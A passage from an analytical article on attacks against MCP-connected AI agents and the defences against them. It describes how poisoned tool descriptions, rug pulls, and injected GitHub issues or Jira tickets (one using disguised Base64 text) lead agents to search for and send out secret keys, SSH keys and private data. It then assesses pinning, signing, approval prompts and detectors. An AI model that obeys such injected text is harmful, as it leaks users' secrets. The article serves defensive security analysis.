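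Rejecting duplicate tool names is still sensible, but it catches only exact matches. An attacker can give a tool a similar name and rely on its description to get the model to choose it. Rejecting duplicates also lets a malicious server cause an outage by copying a name, since the agent won't start with both tools. An outage does much less harm than theft, and the user finds out about it.

### Attacks through several tools

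Elastic illustrates orchestration injection with a tool called `send_message`, which takes a message, a recipient and a side note. The tool's description says that it works only if the note contains the value of a secret key, and that the model can find the key with `grep_search`, a text search built into GitHub Copilot. Copilot often runs its built-in tools without asking the user, so it could search for the key without interruption.

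This attack is very similar to the one with Invariant's adding tool, which also collected secrets through a side note, but Elastic adds the pre-approved search. That removes only one of the user's chances to object, because the agent still has to call `send_message` with the key among its arguments. A client that asks the user to approve that call and shows the arguments in full would reveal the theft, but a user who has allowed all calls would not see it.

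The cases Beretta and colleagues take from other researchers are more worrying, because in two of them none of the tools is malicious. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a user who has connected Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to a GitHub account with one public project and several private ones. Anyone can file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public project. In the issue, the attacker requested a section about the project's author and encouraged the agent to include everything it could find. When the user asked Claude to look at the open issues, it read the private projects and put what it found into a proposed change to the public one. The leak included the names of private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

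The attacker controlled only the text of one issue. GitHub's server worked as designed, so nobody could have found the problem by inspecting the tools. Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each call by default, but Invariant Labs say that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. GitHub (2025) later began scanning for credentials in the data that agents exchange with public projects. This blocks a common way of stealing access tokens, but it would not have detected a salary or a plan to move abroad.

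The Jira case works the same way. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* shows a malicious ticket making Cursor leak secrets from a user's files. Snyk Labs' *What is the "Cursor + Jira MCP 0-Click" vulnerability?* (2025) dates the finding to 1 August 2025 and credits it to Marina Simakov. The attacker does not need access to Jira, because many companies automatically turn customers' support emails into tickets (Willison, *When a Jira Ticket Can Steal Your Secrets*, 2025).

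The ticket contained Base64 text that looked like part of an error report. The decoded text attributed the error to a "rotten apple" in the code and described an apple as a long string that begins the way many access tokens do. Beretta and colleagues say such innocent wording easily gets past an agent's guardrails. The demonstration supports this for one product, and its disguise is cleverer than their Base64 example because encoded values are normal in error reports.

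Attacks through data also work beyond researchers' own accounts. Hackread's *Agentjacking* describes how the security company Tenet used false error reports in Sentry, a service that collects errors from running software, to get AI assistants at more than 100 organisations to run its test code. Tenet informed Sentry in June 2026, and Sentry blocked the specific text Tenet had used, but an attacker could presumably reword it.

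In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, "confused deputy" attacks, which arrived in tool results, succeeded 25.7% of the time, close to the 27.2% for poisoned tool descriptions. Those tool results came from a malicious server, but the model receives text from an honest server in the same way.

In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) divide these attacks into three steps. One tool brings in the attacker's text, another reads private data, and another sends the data out. They examined 12,230 tools on 1,360 servers and judged that 1,062 of the tools and 370 of the servers (27.2%) could help in such an attack. The count includes tools that work as intended, such as email tools that have to be able to send email, and most of the tools counted probably do nothing wrong. The danger arises when one agent has tools for all three steps, which can come from three servers that are each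 safe alone.

Beretta and colleagues' last case, Repello AI's *SSH Key Exfiltration via MCP Tool Poisoning*, does involve a malicious tool. In their account, a developer installs a tool for analysing Docker commands, and the attacker later adds an encoded command to its description, presented as a set-up step. The command collects the developer's SSH keys and sends them to the attacker. This is a rug pull that delivers tool poisoning. They wrongly say that the MCP server interprets the instructions and runs the command. The server only supplies the description, and the model has to follow it using another tool that can run commands.

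Elastic Security Labs correctly says that the command takes public keys, but also wrongly warns that the attacker could use them to gain access to any system that accepts them. A public key does not give access. A user puts it on each machine they want to log in to, and the machine uses it to check that they hold the matching private key, which stays on their own computer. The public keys alone might reveal a user name or the name of a machine. The demonstration is still serious, because an attacker who can get an agent to run that command can probably get it to run one that copies the private keys instead.

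## The recommended defences and how well they work

Beretta and colleagues end with seven recommendations, most of them only a sentence or two long. They do not match these to particular attacks, but the examples in the rest of the article make that possible:

| Recommendation | What it does | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Run clients and servers in a sandbox | Limits what malicious or faulty software can reach on the user's machine | Theft of data that the agent reaches online with the user's permission |
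| Give the agent as little access as possible | Limits the damage from every kind of attack | Misuse of access that the task requires |
| Connect only to trusted third-party servers | Stops most poisoned definitions, shadowing and fake tools | Malicious text in issues and tickets; a trusted publisher who turns malicious |
| Inspect prompts and code | Stops visible malicious instructions and some flaws in code | Later changes; code on remote servers |
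| Choose a mature client | Supplies approval requests, permissions and logs | Varies with the client |
| Require human approval for sensitive operations | Stops calls that look wrong to a user who reads them | Theft inside a tool's own code; approval out of habit |
| Log all tool calls and review the logs | Records attacks, usually too late to stop them | Whatever the server does after it receives a call |

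Sandboxing and limiting access are the most valuable of the recommended defences, because they work even if nobody notices the attack. A sandbox confines a program to certain files and connections. Beretta and colleagues suggest running both clients and servers in Docker containers. In the attack with the adding tool, the agent itself read the user's SSH key and handed it over, so running the agent in a container without the key would have protected it, but a container around the malicious server would not. Neither container would have protected the private GitHub projects, which the agent reached through GitHub's own server, but an access token limited to the one public project would have.

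Shaikh and Montaruli found an accidental example of containment. Attacks on agents built with the framework AG2 succeeded in only 4.6% of runs, and no request reached the researchers' logging server. The models still generated the malicious calls, but AG2 rarely completed the ones that would have sent data out. A different set-up would let those calls through, and AG2 may also block legitimate work, so this isn't a good reason to choose it. But the result suggests that restricting outgoing calls can protect an agent even after its model has been manipulated.

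The article needs to define "trusted sources" but does not. A user who checked whether Postmark had published postmark-mcp would have avoided the package, but one who relied on download counts or the clean early versions would not have. A log of tool calls would not have recorded the theft, because it happened inside the server.

Inspecting code is also hard to do well. Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *VIPER-MCP*, ran an automated auditor on 39,884 open-source server repositories and confirmed 106 previously unknown flaws that let outside text reach a dangerous operation, such as a system command. In their comparison, two earlier scanners missed 64–73% of such flaws, while the new auditor missed 7.7%. One of the 106 was in a file-writing tool, and nothing in the tool's description suggested the flaw. The auditor looks for careless code, so it probably wouldn't flag a line written deliberately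 to copy emails to a stranger.

### Pinning and signed definitions

Invariant Labs made three recommendations in April 2025 for people who build clients. A client should show users the full description of each tool and mark which parts the model reads. It should pin servers and tools, meaning it accepts only the versions the user approved. It should also control the flow of data between servers, for which Invariant Labs suggests its own product.

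The first defence makes Elastic's advice to inspect prompts practical, since users cannot inspect text that the client hides. The third defence has no real equivalent on Elastic's list, but it would not have stopped the GitHub leak, which passed through a single server. Preventing that leak would have required a rule separating private projects from public ones.

Pinning, which ties a user's approval to a specific version of a tool, is the most surprising omission from Elastic's seven recommendations. None of them would reliably catch a rug pull, one of the article's main attacks, in which a tool turns malicious after the user has approved it. A user who inspects the tool before approving it sees only the harmless version.

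A pin usually relies on a hash, a short value that a standard function such as SHA-256 computes from a text. When the user approves a tool, the client hashes its name, description and input schema and stores the result. The next time the client fetches the definition, it computes the hash again and compares the two. Changing a single character gives a different hash, so the client can block the tool until the user has reviewed the new text. This takes almost no computation, but the client has to keep the hashes between sessions.

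A matching hash shows only that the definition has not changed, so the check will still pass if the first version was malicious. MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026), a design document for a product that polices MCP traffic, rejects automatically pinning a hash the first time it appears, for security reasons, and requires an administrator to approve each one.

A hash of the definition also doesn't cover the code, so the malicious update to postmark-mcp would have passed a hash check. Pinning the package to an earlier version would have protected users, but a user who had pinned mcp-remote to an old version would have missed the fix for its critical flaw. Users of a remote server have no package to pin.

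Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, add a digital signature. The tool's provider signs the whole definition, including a version number and a list of permissions, with a private key. The client checks the signature with the matching public key, compares the definition with the last one the user approved, and asks for approval again if the version or the content has changed. A signature identifies the provider, which a hash cannot do. An attacker could copy a well-known company's tool word for word but could not sign the copy as that company, provided the client has a reliable way of getting the company's real public key.

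Bhatt and colleagues say that this design prevents both tool poisoning and rug pulls, but by tool poisoning they mean a malicious tool that poses as a legitimate one. A provider with a valid key can still sign a description full of hidden instructions. The claim about rug pulls is also too strong, because the signature doesn't change if the tool's definition stays the same. In their own example, the operator of a wallpaper tool changes the server's code so that it uploads the user's financial documents, while the tool is still labelled version 1.0. They suggest adding a hash of the tool's API contract, the formal description of what requests a service accepts and what it returns, but code can start copying files without any change to that contract.

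Developers can already try the design with *Model Context Protocol Python SDK with ETDI Security*, an implementation that also works with existing, unsigned servers. That compatibility makes it easier to adopt, but it protects only tools whose providers sign them.

### Approval by users who do not read

In its advice on human approval, Elastic tells users to avoid "always allow", but it also observes that users now accept tool calls wholesale. If that is right, the advice will probably change little, because approving each call without reading it gives about the same protection as "always allow".

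One advantage of Elastic's recommendation is that it requires approval only for sensitive operations, and users might pay more attention to fewer requests. It is usually best to request approval just before data is sent out or money is transferred. In Elastic's `send_message` example, that means requesting it before the message containing the secret key is sent, not before the earlier text search.

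Someone has to decide which operations are sensitive enough to need approval, and the easiest source of information is the server. MCP lets a server label a tool as read-only or destructive, but a March 2026 post about these labels stresses that each is only a hint (Model Context Protocol, 2026). If a client skips approval for every tool labelled "read-only", a malicious server can avoid the check by mislabelling its tools. The user or the client's maker should decide which operations need approval.

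Approval also works only if the user can see what is wrong. Cursor's approval window hid the stolen key in Invariant Labs' test, and no window could have shown the copy that postmark-mcp's code added. Nor is anyone available to approve actions when an agent works overnight. So approval is worth having for a few consequential actions, but it is a weak main defence.

### Detecting poisoned definitions

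Beretta and colleagues also show how to automate inspection. They give a language model a server's tool definitions and ask whether any show signs of malicious activity, such as data theft, misdirection, added web addresses or contact details, commands with elevated permissions, or encoded text. For each tool, the model returns a label of 0 or 1 and a reason.

Elastic reports results for four tools. The model passes the harmless `add` and flags the rhyming database tool, the leaking formatter and the quote tool that skims payments. Elastic calls this a demonstration, not "a production-ready approach". That is fair, because four tools are too few to estimate an error rate, and all four are easy to classify. Two of the three malicious descriptions contain emphatic commands, and the third contains a request for the entire conversation. The `add` tool is so plain that it hardly tests for false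 alarms.

Although they say that they use the prompt throughout the article, they print no result for several of their other examples. It would probably catch `send_message`, whose description openly asks for a secret key. Others look much harder:

- The fake `read_text_file` is harmful only in its code, which the example does not show.
- A rug pull passes if the check runs only at approval, so the client would have to repeat it after every change.
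- The attacks through a GitHub issue and a Jira ticket involve no malicious definition, so there is nothing for the prompt to find.

Shaikh and Montaruli tested a simpler detector that does not use a model on their 45 attack scenarios and on 125 harmless tool descriptions from ten public servers. It looks for patterns typical of instructions (a command followed by a tool's name or a web address), encoded text, and descriptions longer than 500 characters. It rejected 20 scenarios (44.4%) and flagged 9 harmless descriptions (7.2%). Six of those nine legitimately mentioned another tool, for instance to recommend it instead. In the scenarios it missed, the attack was outside the description or used wording that the patterns did not cover.

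These rates look worse when poisoned tools are rare. If a company scanned 1,000 tools and 10 were poisoned, a share assumed only for illustration, the scanner would catch about 4 of the 10 and raise about 71 false alarms among the other 990. Roughly 1 flagged tool in 17 would be poisoned. These figures are approximate because they apply a rate measured per scenario to individual tools, and some scenarios include several descriptions. A security team could read the 75 flagged descriptions in an afternoon. The bigger problem is the 6 poisoned tools that the scanner misses, especially if people then trust them because they were scanned.

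The encoding and length checks caught no attacks that the pattern check had missed, and they caused three of the nine false alarms. Using the pattern check alone would cut the false alarms in the example to about 48.

Trained classifiers have done much better in testing. Mattsson, Nyberg and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning-Based Detection of MCP Attacks*, trained three kinds of model on harmless tool descriptions from public servers and poisoned ones from the MCPTox benchmark. None of the three made a mistake on the 142 descriptions held back for testing. A set of hand-written rules from Cisco's MCP scanner caught 10 of the 48 poisoned descriptions and wrongly flagged 6 of the 94 harmless ones.

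The perfect score probably reflects the data as much as the classifiers. Every poisoned description used in training and testing came from MCPTox, so a model could do well by learning how that benchmark's attacks are written. When Mattsson and colleagues examined which words pushed one of the classifiers towards "malicious", they found "must", "should" and "will", which honest descriptions also use. They warn that the models will have difficulty with attacks that differ substantially from the training data, and they tested only English. Even without these problems, finding no false alarms in 94 harmless descriptions is compatible with a true rate of about 3%, which would mean about 30 false alarms in the example above.

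Another approach is to monitor the agent's own model. Shaikh and Montaruli cite MindGuard, which examines what the model attends to when it chooses a tool call and reaches a precision of 94–99%. Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, falls when attacks are rarer than in the test. MindGuard also needs access to the model's internals, which companies that sell models through an interface do not provide. Some poisoned descriptions evade detectors whatever method they use.

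A scanner is still worth running because it takes few resources and catches crude attacks. It makes sense as an addition to restricted access and pinning, and Shaikh and Montaruli also advise against using one alone.

### Who should do the checking

Most users will not build these defences themselves, so the software has to include them. Shaikh and Montaruli's code review found that none of the 12 frameworks deliberately checks tool descriptions. The frameworks do not look for instructions, web addresses or encoded text, and they set no limit on length. Agno can ask the user to confirm a call, and smolagents can run code in a sandbox, but both pass the poisoned description to the model unchanged. Attacks succeeded most often on smolagents, in 34.4% of valid runs, which Shaikh and Montaruli attribute to the way it presents tools to the model as Python code.

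They sent five reports to four organisations, and all five were rejected:

- The maintainers of the MCP development kit said that protection against rug pulls was the host application's job.
- LangChain rejected two reports. It said that its library is supposed to pass on information exactly as the server supplies it and is "not the appropriate place for any sort of validation". In reply to the second report, which said that the library skips a check of tool arguments, it answered that this was intended.
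- Microsoft said that an attacker would already have to control the server, and that the documentation for its AutoGen framework describes MCP servers as trusted.
- deepset, which makes Haystack, called the behaviour "trusted configuration" and said that users should vet outside servers as they would any other service. It did promise to explain the risk more clearly in its documentation.

Each answer is reasonable on its own. A library that silently rewrote descriptions would cause bugs, and Elastic's advice to use only trusted servers rests on the same assumption as Microsoft's. But together they leave most of the work to the user, who often cannot see the description and has no easy way to tell if it has changed. Shaikh and Montaruli call this a "structural accountability vacuum". The number of attacks the scanner missed is a decent reason to leave out a content filter. The case for leaving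 out change detection is much weaker, because detecting changes takes few resources, does not require judging the text, and fits naturally in the software that fetches the definitions.

### The July 2026 specification

The MCP specification could require clients to check tool definitions, but its latest version does not. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) strongly recommends, but does not require, that clients ask the user to confirm sensitive operations, show the inputs before calling a tool, validate results before the model sees them, set time limits and keep logs. The first version, Model Context Protocol (2024), made the same five recommendations before anyone had published the attacks in Elastic's article. The overview of Model Context Protocol's November 2025 version is stricter on one point, requiring applications to get explicit consent before using any tool. That is hard to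 reconcile with "always allow" unless a single blanket approval counts as consent.

The page on tools has some useful advice about name collisions. Clients that combine several servers should tell identical tool names apart, for example by putting a server identifier in front of each. They should not use the server's own name as the identifier, because two servers can share one. This avoids the outage that can occur when Pydantic AI rejects duplicate names, although a model could still pick the fake tool.

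Model Context Protocol (2026) lists changes for July 2026 that mostly concern scaling and authorization, and none requires pinning or signatures. A server may no longer vary its tools from one connection to the next or change them as a side effect of another request, but it may still change them over time. Servers must also state how long a client can reuse its stored copy of the tool list, which is five minutes in the specification's example. When that period ends, the client fetches a new list and could easily compare the old definitions with the new, but the specification contains no instruction to do so.

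The revision also introduces identifiers that need protecting. The protocol no longer keeps track of sessions, so a server that needs to keep data between calls, such as a shopping basket, gives the model an identifier to pass back later. The official announcement, Model Context Protocol (2026), presents the model's ability to see this identifier as an advantage. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, points out that an attacker might obtain or plant one through prompt injection, and argues that the revision moves the burden of security onto developers and the machines where agents run. The danger is greatest on servers without logins, where the identifier works like a password. For other servers, the specification advises checking on every call that the caller is entitled to use the identifier, which would make a stolen one much less useful.

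Work on pinning continues outside the specification. One proposal, SEP-1766, would require servers to publish a SHA-256 hash for every tool. This would help only if clients compared the hash with one they had stored earlier, because a malicious server can publish a new hash along with its new description. The proposal was still open on 1 May 2026, according to MCP Hangar, which decided to build the feature without waiting. A draft submitted to the IETF, the body behind many internet standards, covers signing, pinning and the detection of rug pulls. Companies can also put a checkpoint between their agents and outside servers. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* describes one that raises an alert when a tool's schema differs from a stored baseline.
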